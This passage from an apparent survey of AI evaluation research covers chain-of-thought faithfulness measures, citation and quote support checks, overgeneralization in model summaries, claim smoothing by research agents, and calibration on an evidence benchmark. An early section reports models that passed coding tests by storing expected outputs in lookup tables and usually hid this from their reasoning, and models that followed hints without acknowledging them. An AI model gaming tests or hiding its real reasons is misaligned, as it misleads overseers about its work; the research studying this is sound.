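Suppose the burglary model normally gives "refer" a probability of 90%. If this falls to 70% when the answer cannot draw on the file, the direct effect is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3), or about 0.12. If the probability falls from 90% to 50% when the answer cannot draw on the reasoning, necessity is about 0.37. A faithful chain should have a low direct effect and high necessity.

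The block does not separate the routes completely. The model could read the file while it wrote the chain, so its internal state at each word can carry information about the postcode even if no word mentions it. The model can still use that information when it answers. A low direct effect therefore doesn't guarantee that a person reading the chain has all the information the model used.

Jia and colleagues also calculated gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to the model's representation of each word would affect the answer. If the chain is faithful, it should account for a large share of this sensitivity and the prompt for a small share. To measure sufficiency, they gave the chain to a separate model and calculated how uncertain that model was about the answer. Leakage can distort this measure, since a chain that ends with "so the answer is C" reveals the answer whether or not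 its reasoning supports C.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity score based on blocking attention ranked DeepSeek higher. Jia and colleagues consider that score unreliable. However, with only two models, any measure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. Mentioning the hint also indicates that a chain is complete, and a less complete chain can be more necessary to the answer.

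They then changed how reinforcement learning updates the model. In the most consistent of their four methods, only the words of the reasoning directly affect the update. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty programs but could earn the reward by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests in a lookup table. Models trained the ordinary way often did this and almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. Models trained with the new method still cheated, but they usually included the table in their reasoning. In another experiment, a model trained with the new method on mathematics without hints was later given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but its reasoning was much more likely to include the hint.

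### Pruning steps that the answer does not need

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to shorten chains. A chain counts as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. To score a step, the method discards it and everything after it, and a model writes several alternative continuations that may not restate the discarded text. Another model then grades each alternative on whether it is coherent and reaches the correct answer. If V is the grade, from 0 to 1, and k is the number of alternatives, then:

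step score = 1 − (1/k) × Σ V(alternative)

If four of five alternatives succeed, the step scores 0.2. The method drops steps that score at or below a chosen threshold. In a simple deletion test, a step can look unnecessary because a paraphrase of it appears later in the chain. This method avoids that problem because the alternatives cannot repeat the discarded step.

The table shows the effect on chains written by QwQ-32B-Preview, with another model writing the alternatives.

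| Questions | Words, before → after | Steps, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM-8k) | 356 → 59 | 24 → 3 | 93.3% → 97.9% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 474 → 216 | 18 → 7 | 83.2% → 88.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 743 → 201 | 50 → 11 | 87.6% → 94.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1,719 → 1,479 | 109 → 77 | 43.3% → 56.7% |

The method used the correct answers to decide what to keep, so these gains in accuracy do not show what would happen on questions whose answers are unknown. Training three small models on 1,229 pruned chains was a fairer test. The chains they then wrote on MATH-500 were 21% to 41% shorter, and their accuracy rose by 0.9 to 7.1 points. Pruning was not always the reason for the improvement, since one model scored 81.6% after training on the same chains unpruned, compared with 78.2% after training on the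 pruned ones.

Yu and colleagues score each step by how much it contributes to the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gives. The method therefore cannot explain a wrong answer. It also discards a step if the model can easily reach the answer another way, even when a human reader needs that step to follow the argument.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler test to 16 models on up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence from a model's written reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer. They also showed the model the question with each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produced the original answer. The table gives results for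 judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and for school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews, necessity | Reviews, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
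| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish genuine reasoning, where individual steps matter, from decoration, where neither the steps nor the chain as a whole makes much difference. Scaffolding falls between the two, where reasoning raises accuracy but no particular step matters. Their example is Kimi, whose accuracy in mathematics rose from 2% without reasoning to 96% with it. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 received, is the best predictor of genuine reasoning.

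Some of the figures behind these conclusions are too low to be believable. A review has only two possible labels, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it could see the review and a sentence of its own reasoning. Kimi labeled only 3% of reviews correctly when it answered without reasoning. The program that extracted the answers probably failed to find them in many replies, which would make necessity look high and sufficiency look low. Basu and Chakraborty found one such error in a news-sorting task, and fixing it cut Claude's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

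The low necessity figures are less likely to come from this problem, but they have other possible explanations. The model saw the question again each time, so it could solve an easy problem from scratch. The remaining sentences may also have contained the answer. Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always stated the answer near the end of its chain. Deleting an earlier sentence, unlike cutting the chain short, leaves that statement in place.

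### Can redundancy explain the low scores?

A model might also have several independent lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this cannot explain the lowest scores. If there are k such lines, deleting one sentence can disrupt at most one of them, so they reason that necessity is at most 1/k. Rearranging gives:

k ≤ 1 / necessity

For GPT-5.4's reviews, necessity is 0.001, so k is at most 1,000 and could be 2. Basu and Chakraborty mistake this upper limit for a lower one and so reject redundancy as absurd. As in the earlier cases of overdetermination, necessity can fall to zero when two lines of reasoning are each enough for the answer.

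One of the paper's experiments suggests that repetition lowers necessity. It used artificial reviews with either a single clue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude's necessity was 3% with a single clue and 35% with conflicting clues. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. When a review contains only one clue, every sentence of the reasoning is likely to repeat it, so deleting one sentence removes little information. The same model's reasoning can therefore seem decorative on one input and useful on another.

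### Comparing stated support with actual dependence

Readers can usually tell which earlier steps a new step is supposed to follow from. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared this stated support with what the model's predictions depend on. For each step and for the final answer, a separate language model picked a smallest set of earlier steps that would be enough to derive it. The researchers then hid the earlier steps outside that set and measured how much the model's word-by-word predictions changed (D1). Then they hid the supporting steps too and measured the further change (D2).

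unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

In the burglary chain, the two dates support the statement that the loss came two weeks into the policy. If the model's prediction of that statement also depended on an earlier remark about the customer's neighborhood, D1 and the score would both rise.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. When they instead gave the model a hidden outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole chain rose, though only from 17.7% to 18.9% on the easier problems. The measure therefore detected whether the hidden help was with the answer or the reasoning, but the changes were small.

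Across the models tested, answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Unfaithfulness was not consistently linked to whether the answers were correct. This makes sense, because a model can follow its stated reasons exactly and still start from a false premise.

Liu and colleagues also identified steps that did not lead to the answer. In Qwen's ordinary responses to the easier mathematics problems, these steps accounted for about 8% of the total dependence on earlier steps. When they removed all such steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

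### What an unchanged answer can mean

If deleting a step doesn't change the model's conclusion, the step may have had no effect on it, or another step may make the same point. A tester can check which by deleting every version of that point together. In the burglary chain, this means deleting both dates and the statement that the loss came after two weeks, and also removing the dates from the file so that the model can't recover them.

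A tester has to delete steps in groups to find out whether several routes lead to the answer. The number of possible groups grows as quickly with the number of steps as it does with the number of input features.

A step may also be a check. Suppose the model adds up the value of the stolen goods and then adds them again in a different order. If both totals agree, deleting the second calculation doesn't change the answer, even though that calculation gives a reader more reason to trust the total. The check would help the model only if the first calculation were wrong, so a tester could insert an error there and see whether the model corrects it more often when it also does the second calculation.

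Tests of a model's internal state can add some evidence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that models answered the same way with and without reasoning. It used a tool that splits that state into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Many of the same features were active in both cases, and removing these shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing other features at random. So even when written reasoning doesn't change the answer, it may draw on concepts that helped produce the answer.

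However, any answer may need some of the shared features, such as those involved in producing an option letter. The amount of overlap was also a poor guide to its importance. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that important shared concepts did not always appear in the written reasoning.

### Causing an answer and proving it

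A chain of reasoning can cause an answer without proving it. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct share of the population with at least four is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%. 6% was not an option, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The chain does well on a test of necessity because the false step changed the answer, but it is a bad argument for 4.67%.

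*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, but it does not follow from the steps as written. Deleting the wrong step might well leave the answer unchanged, yet a reader who relied on that step would be misled.

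Barez and colleagues therefore treat soundness (following correct standards of reasoning) as separate from whether the steps affect the answer. They do not strictly require soundness for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The models that openly wrote lookup tables in their reasoning are a clear example. A reader could see from the reasoning how the models had passed the visible tests, and so had good reason to reject the programs.

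## Comparing the strength of a claim with the sources cited for it

A model can reason soundly from a false premise, and its written reasoning may give no sign of this. Many AI systems therefore cite sources for the facts they state. A citation is a stated reason that a tester can check by comparing the system's claim with what the source reports. Testers usually split an answer into separate claims, pair each with its source, and judge whether the source supports it fully, partly or not at all.

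Suppose an AI system writes "People with knee arthritis should take this supplement" and cites a trial. Half of the trial's 90 participants took the supplement and half took a placebo. Overall, the two groups reported the same amount of pain, but among the 24 women over 65, those who took the supplement reported less. The source is real and about the right subject, but it supports a much weaker claim.

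### Full support or none

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check with a test called ALCE. Models answered questions from 100-word passages and cited up to three passages per sentence. A smaller program, trained to recognize when one text follows from another, then read each sentence with its passages. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the program decides that the passages P fully support the sentence s, and 0 if not. If C is the set of passages that s cites, then:

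citation recall of s = φ(C, s)

c is an irrelevant citation if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

An answer's recall is the share of its sentences that its citations fully support. Given five passages to draw on, ChatGPT averaged 51% recall and GPT-4 averaged 44% on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The program that scored the answers agreed fairly well with human raters, with a kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for the relevance of individual citations.

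Answers with better citations were not always more correct. In another version of the test, ChatGPT answered the Reddit questions from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers covered more of the expected points (18.6% compared with 12.0%), but citation recall fell to 15.5%.

Selecting answers by their recall also made the score less trustworthy. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each factual question in a set, and the program kept the one with the highest recall. Measured recall rose by 8.6 points, but human raters found an improvement of only 4.6 points.

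A strict program would give the supplement recommendation a 0, because the trial does not show that everyone with knee arthritis should take the supplement. It would also give a 0 if the recommendation cited an article about knee surgery, even though the trial supports a narrower claim and the article supports none. A lenient program that accepted any passage on the right subject would give the recommendation a 1 and miss the overstatement.

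Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot detect partial support. This can also lead it to reject good citations. Suppose a sentence says that the supplement reduced pain in older women and had no serious side effects, and cites both the trial, which reports both findings, and a safety review, which covers only the side effects. The program would count the review as irrelevant because the trial supports the whole sentence and the review does not. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar case and presents a method that splits sentences into smaller claims before checking them.

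Citing a relevant source is also much easier than citing one that supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models and scored separately whether the links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the claims (factual accuracy). The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy. When models searched more, factual accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed about the same.

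### Quotes that support part of a claim

A stricter kind of citation requires the model to quote the words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 models, 222 invented clinical questions and four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A program checked that each quote appeared in the guideline. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then read the question, one claim and its quotes, and could use only the quotes as evidence. It wrote out its reasoning, copied the words that supported the claim, and chose one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. If it could not decide between two verdicts, it had to choose the harsher one.

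The judge also classified how a claim went beyond its quotes. The examples here apply the four categories to the supplement trial.

| Shortfall | Quote | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Women over 65 reported less pain | Women over 65 reported less pain and slept better |
| Scope inflation | Women over 65 reported less pain | Participants reported less pain |
| Strength inflation | Women over 65 may benefit | Women over 65 will benefit |
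| Causal upgrade | Taking the supplement was associated with less pain | The supplement reduces pain |

Some claims fit more than one category, but the judge recorded only one shortfall per claim. For example, the recommendation that everyone with knee arthritis should take the supplement applies a finding to a wider group than the source covers and also turns it into advice.

The results below are percentages of all the claims each model made. For the third column, Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions from asking for a short quote to asking for one that supports every point of the claim. For the last column, they had the judge model search the guideline sections for support that the quotes in the original answers had left out.

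| Model | Has an accurate quote | Quotes fully support the claim | The same, with new instructions | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 85.1% |
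| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 29.3% |

Most models could copy a quote accurately, but the quote often left out part of the claim it was meant to support. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week, but its quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. Long claims were fully supported less often, and Claude Opus 5 wrote many of them. But even among claims under 25 words, its quotes fully supported 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

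Exaggeration explains little of these low figures. Across the 14 models, about 87% of the shortfalls were claims that added something the quote did not support, and only about 6% of the claims with an accurate quote overstated a point the quote made. The search found the missing support for most of the additions. Claude Opus 5 usually had good evidence for its claims but quoted too little of it, so longer quotes would help more than cautious wording.

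Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts by hand. One agreed with 91% of them and the other with 89%. Whenever they disagreed with the judge, they rated the claim as better supported, so the judge may be slightly too strict. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still and found full support for 64% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims, compared with 77% for DeepSeek.

A judge that reads only the quote can also miss a limit stated elsewhere in the source. If the AI system quoted only the words "reported less pain than those given a placebo", the judge would pass the claim that participants who took the supplement reported less pain, even though the result applied only to women over 65.

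### Grading how far a paper exceeds its own evidence

A source may overstate its own results. If a trial's abstract recommends a supplement for knee arthritis, a system that repeats the recommendation will match its source even if the trial's results don't support it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures such overstatement by comparing the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its main text, tables and figures.

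Researchers collected 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. To reduce the effect of disagreements between reviewers, they used only papers that every reviewer had given the same overall score. Eight language models identified the claims and the evidence for each by majority vote, then scored the claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

Each model scored a claim once using only the paper, and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Reviewers often object to missing experiments or sweeping conclusions, so James and colleagues expected the reviews to bring the scores closer to expert judgment. But the reviews made little difference, raising the scores by 0.028 on average, and the scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.79.

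James and colleagues used all the scores to train smaller models. They measured success by concordance, which resembles correlation but also penalizes scores that are consistently too high or too low. Training on text alone raised the concordance of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.32 to 0.53, and training on text, figures and tables raised it to 0.58. The best models without this training reached 0.49.

However, the target was the average of the eight models' own scores, so this result mainly shows that a small model can learn to imitate their scoring. The comparison with people covered only 30 claims, rated by two researchers. Their agreement with the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a little below the usual minimum of 0.67.

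James and colleagues rewrote one claim while keeping the evidence the same, to show how the trained model responds to wording. The evidence came from a paper that found that a language model's numerical representations of sentences tended to move toward a central point, the origin, during training. A version that called this movement one of several influences on how the representations are organized scored 0.1. A version that called the movement "consistent" and added an effect the experiments had not directly measured scored 0.6. A version that claimed a formal proof scored 0.85, since the paper contained only experiments.

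The order is sensible, but a model that reacts only to strong words could produce it without using the evidence. The earlier classifiers that judged student essays from the premises alone had a similar weakness. A better test would also keep the wording the same and change the evidence, for example by giving the model a paper that does contain a formal proof. The score for the last version should then fall sharply.

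### Summaries that widen a study's findings

Even when a study describes its results carefully, a summary may not. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- Leaving out who or how many. "Women over 65 in the trial reported less pain" becomes "the supplement reduces pain".
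- Changing the past tense to the present, which extends a result from the people studied to people in general.
- Turning a finding into advice, such as "doctors should recommend the supplement".

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized the trial by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial.

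Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. The table shows the figures for summaries of the same abstracts, prompted either with a simple request or with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

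The instruction made most models' summaries broader. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. They did not test this explanation. Setting the models to produce the least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a more typical setting.

They also compared models with the experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts write for doctors, so press officers or marketing staff might have overgeneralized more.

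These figures measure changes in wording, and not every change is a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader version. For example, in a summary of a trial on irregular heartbeats, they counted the change from "caffeinated coffee did not" to "caffeinated coffee does not", although a large, well-run trial can justify the present tense. The models tested are well over a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

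A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that models may use broad statements such as "the supplement reduces pain" too readily because they treat such statements as more credible than people do.

### Reports that smooth over contrary findings

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have to combine many sources that may disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies "smoothing", in which a conclusion drawn from several sources has some support in them but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

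The SmoothScore method first extracts a report's main conclusions, including any caveats. It then collects the full text of every source the report cites and searches each one twice. A "support agent" looks for findings that back the conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" looks for findings that contradict or limit it, as well as evidence about alternatives. Each finding comes with an exact quote and a strength rating from 1 to 5. In the supplement trial, the support agent would find the result for women over 65, and the skeptic agent would find that the participants as a whole did not benefit.

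The method then groups findings by topic, so that evidence for and against the same part of a claim appears together. For one claim about training methods, the agents found 61 items supporting it and 77 against it. The judge model, GPT-5, has instructions not to decide by counting items, because several quotes may repeat one finding. It scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make the conclusion fair to the evidence. The last column gives rough examples for the supplement trial.

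| Score | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | In a small trial, women over 65 reported less pain, but participants overall did not |
| 2 | Add a caveat | In a small trial, women over 65 reported less pain |
| 3 | Revise the scope or certainty | The supplement relieves knee pain in older women |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or make it mixed | The supplement relieves knee arthritis pain |
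| 5 | Replace the conclusion | The supplement cures arthritis |

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four collections of research questions. These are the results for the largest collection, which has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
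| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

In every collection, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. Some reports claimed that methods that had each worked separately would work together, although no source had tested the combination. Others left out the conditions of an experiment or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising also seemed to encourage smoothing, because they pushed the system to choose one.

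Gemini cited about 39 sources per report and Luna about 9, so the skeptic agent had more places to find objections in Gemini's reports. This probably does not explain much of the difference in their scores, because within each system, reports that cited more sources scored hardly any worse than those that cited fewer.

The scores are less certain for individual conclusions. Two of the researchers also scored 73 conclusions. The judge's score matched one researcher's 56% of the time and was within a point 93% of the time, about as close as the two researchers' scores were to each other. But of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or higher, that researcher scored only 62% that high. The same researcher also found a smaller gap between Gemini and Luna, 0.75 points compared with the judge's 1.33. The evidence that Gemini smooths more than Luna is therefore stronger than the evidence for the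 exact percentages.

One cause may be that the systems read very little of what they cite. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results. Singha Roy and colleagues had both systems write their reports again, this time giving them the full text of the cited sources, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

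| What the system received | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full sources | 23% | 51% |
| Full sources and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions to be careful worked best when the systems also had the evidence they needed to follow those instructions. The resulting reports were no vaguer than the originals. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long and had only slightly fewer conclusions.

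### Wrong, repeated and missing studies

Comparing a claim with its source cannot show whether the source is right. If researchers test a useless supplement in ten unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one group will show a significant difference by luck. If women over 65 were such a group, the claim "Women over 65 in this trial reported less pain" would match its source but give little reason to think the supplement works.

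A journal may have retracted the cited source. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. In a test of 34,070 other articles, there were only 28 false reports of a retraction. A system therefore needs to look up an article's current status, since a retracted article can still match a claim perfectly.

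Several citations can also come from one study. Suppose an AI system cites the supplement trial's main paper, a conference paper on the trial and a later analysis of the same results. Each citation may pass the check, but treating the three as independent evidence would count the trial three times, just as a paraphrase can make the missing receipts count twice in the burglary claim.

Medical reviewers try to avoid counting a study more than once by linking its reports and treating the study as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether models also do this when given several publications from one clinical trial. Models gave the publications too much combined weight, even when they could recognize in a separate task that they came from the same trial. Asking a model whether two papers share a trial is therefore not enough to show that it will count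 the trial once.

A follow-up report can still add evidence, because it may contain new measurements. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) studies this kind of partial overlap. It gives models repeated evidence from one source with four degrees of overlap, and compares their answers with the exact probability that Bayes' rule gives for each degree.

Omitted sources are the hardest problem to detect. SmoothScore looks for contrary evidence only in the sources a report cites. If five larger trials found no benefit from the supplement and the report cites none of them, the skeptic agent will not find them. A system could improve its score by citing fewer sources that contradict its conclusion. A tester has to search for relevant studies independently to detect these omissions.

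That search may still miss unpublished trials. Researchers often leave results unpublished when they find no effect, so published studies can make a treatment look better than it is. *Generics in science communication* notes that experts who combine studies are trained to correct for this bias, while language models may not detect it.

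## Whether models can judge the strength of evidence

Many automatic checks use a judge model to score arguments, grade explanations or decide whether a quotation supports a claim. These checks can be no more reliable than the judge's estimates of how strong the evidence is. If a judge treats missing receipts as near-proof of fraud, it will approve a weak explanation for refusing to pay, even if the rest of the check is well designed.

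Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with people's, but people often disagree about whether reasons are enough to support a conclusion. When the outcome of each case is known, it provides a better standard.

### How evidence changes stated confidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) used science, trivia and school mathematics questions to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o change their confidence in the direction Bayes' rule requires. Good evidence raised the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on all three kinds of question.

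An irrelevant passage should make no difference, but when GPT-3.5 was given one that belonged to a different science question, its confidence fell from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. In mathematics, a solution with false steps raised its confidence from 74% to 93% but lowered its accuracy from 8% to 2%, as would happen if the model simply accepted whatever solution it was given. Both models also stated higher confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but their answers were not always more accurate.

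These models are now far out of date. The tests also mainly show whether confidence moved in the right direction, but judging the strength of evidence requires getting the size of the change right too.

### EDB-Bio: predicting experiments from related results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, tests whether models can judge the strength of evidence. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments have already tested. Each is about whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant is linked to a human trait.

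The researchers hide the result that settles the hypothesis. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some deliberately irrelevant, and states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the other experiments, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it in skin cancer cells. The researchers reveal these other results one by one and ask for a new probability each time to see how each result changes the forecast.

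They measure the forecasts with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, then:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses in each domain are true, so a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always answers 50%, the base rate, scores 0.25. The researchers also measure ranking ability with AUROC, the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

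The table shows the results for 6,000 test hypotheses. Ibis0 is a model the researchers made by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on this task. "Direct" means the model gave a probability without reasoning first.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, direct | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
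| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than the score for always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low and differed from the actual frequency of true hypotheses by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the direct version of Ibis0.

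Low probabilities would often be sensible outside the benchmark. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements and 10% of the gene tests were positive, and the researchers chose cases so that half the hypotheses were true. Claude scored 0.202 in the third domain, which comes from a catalog of mostly positive findings. That is well below 0.25, while its scores in the other two domains were 0.338 and 0.292. This suggests that the models' main problem was a wrong prior, but telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) only modestly and made their ranking worse.

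The last column shows the results after the researchers adjusted each model's probabilities using cases with known outcomes. They fitted the adjustment on half the cases and applied it to the other half. Both frontier models then clearly beat the base-rate forecast, with almost no change in ranking. Their original probabilities therefore contained useful information but were not reliable as stated.

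### Measuring whether updates are too large

Besides starting from a wrong prior, a model can react too strongly to each new result. Suppose a judge raises the probability of fraud from 5% to 30% when it learns that a customer has no receipts. The odds rise from 1/19 to 3/7, a factor of about 8, so the judge has given the missing receipts a weight of 9.1 decibans. If the insurer's records show that missing receipts only double the odds, the correct weight is 3.0 decibans, about a third of the weight the judge gave them.

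EDB-Bio has no exact weight for each result, so the researchers estimate the right size from many cases. They sort a model's updates into groups by size. Among cases with similar starting probabilities, they then compare how often the hypothesis was true after a large update and after an update near zero. A slope called β relates the difference in actual log-odds to the difference in the size of the updates:

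- If β is 1, updates are the right size on average.
- If β is below 1, updates are too large. In the receipts example, β would be 3.0 / 9.1, or about 0.33.
- If β is above 1, updates are too small.

Every model had a β below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The direct version of Ibis0 had a β of 0.89, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between the two.

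The frontier models gave probabilities that were too low and also overreacted to evidence. Both can happen because large updates in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a model can start at 10%, jump to 40% after one result and drop back to 10% after the next. After all 16 results, Claude had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans toward the right answer, which multiplies the odds by less than 1.4.

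Random variation probably exaggerates the overreaction, because the researchers asked for each of these probabilities only once. If a model would answer 30% on one run and 40% on another, some of its apparent updates have nothing to do with the evidence, and this lowers β. Random variation can't explain every low value, though, because the classifier version of Ibis0 always gives the same answer to the same input and still had a β of 0.41.

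The slope of 0.89 for direct Ibis0 excludes the 68% of steps in which the model repeated its previous probability exactly. It therefore shows that the model's updates were about the right size when it made them, but not whether it should have updated more often.

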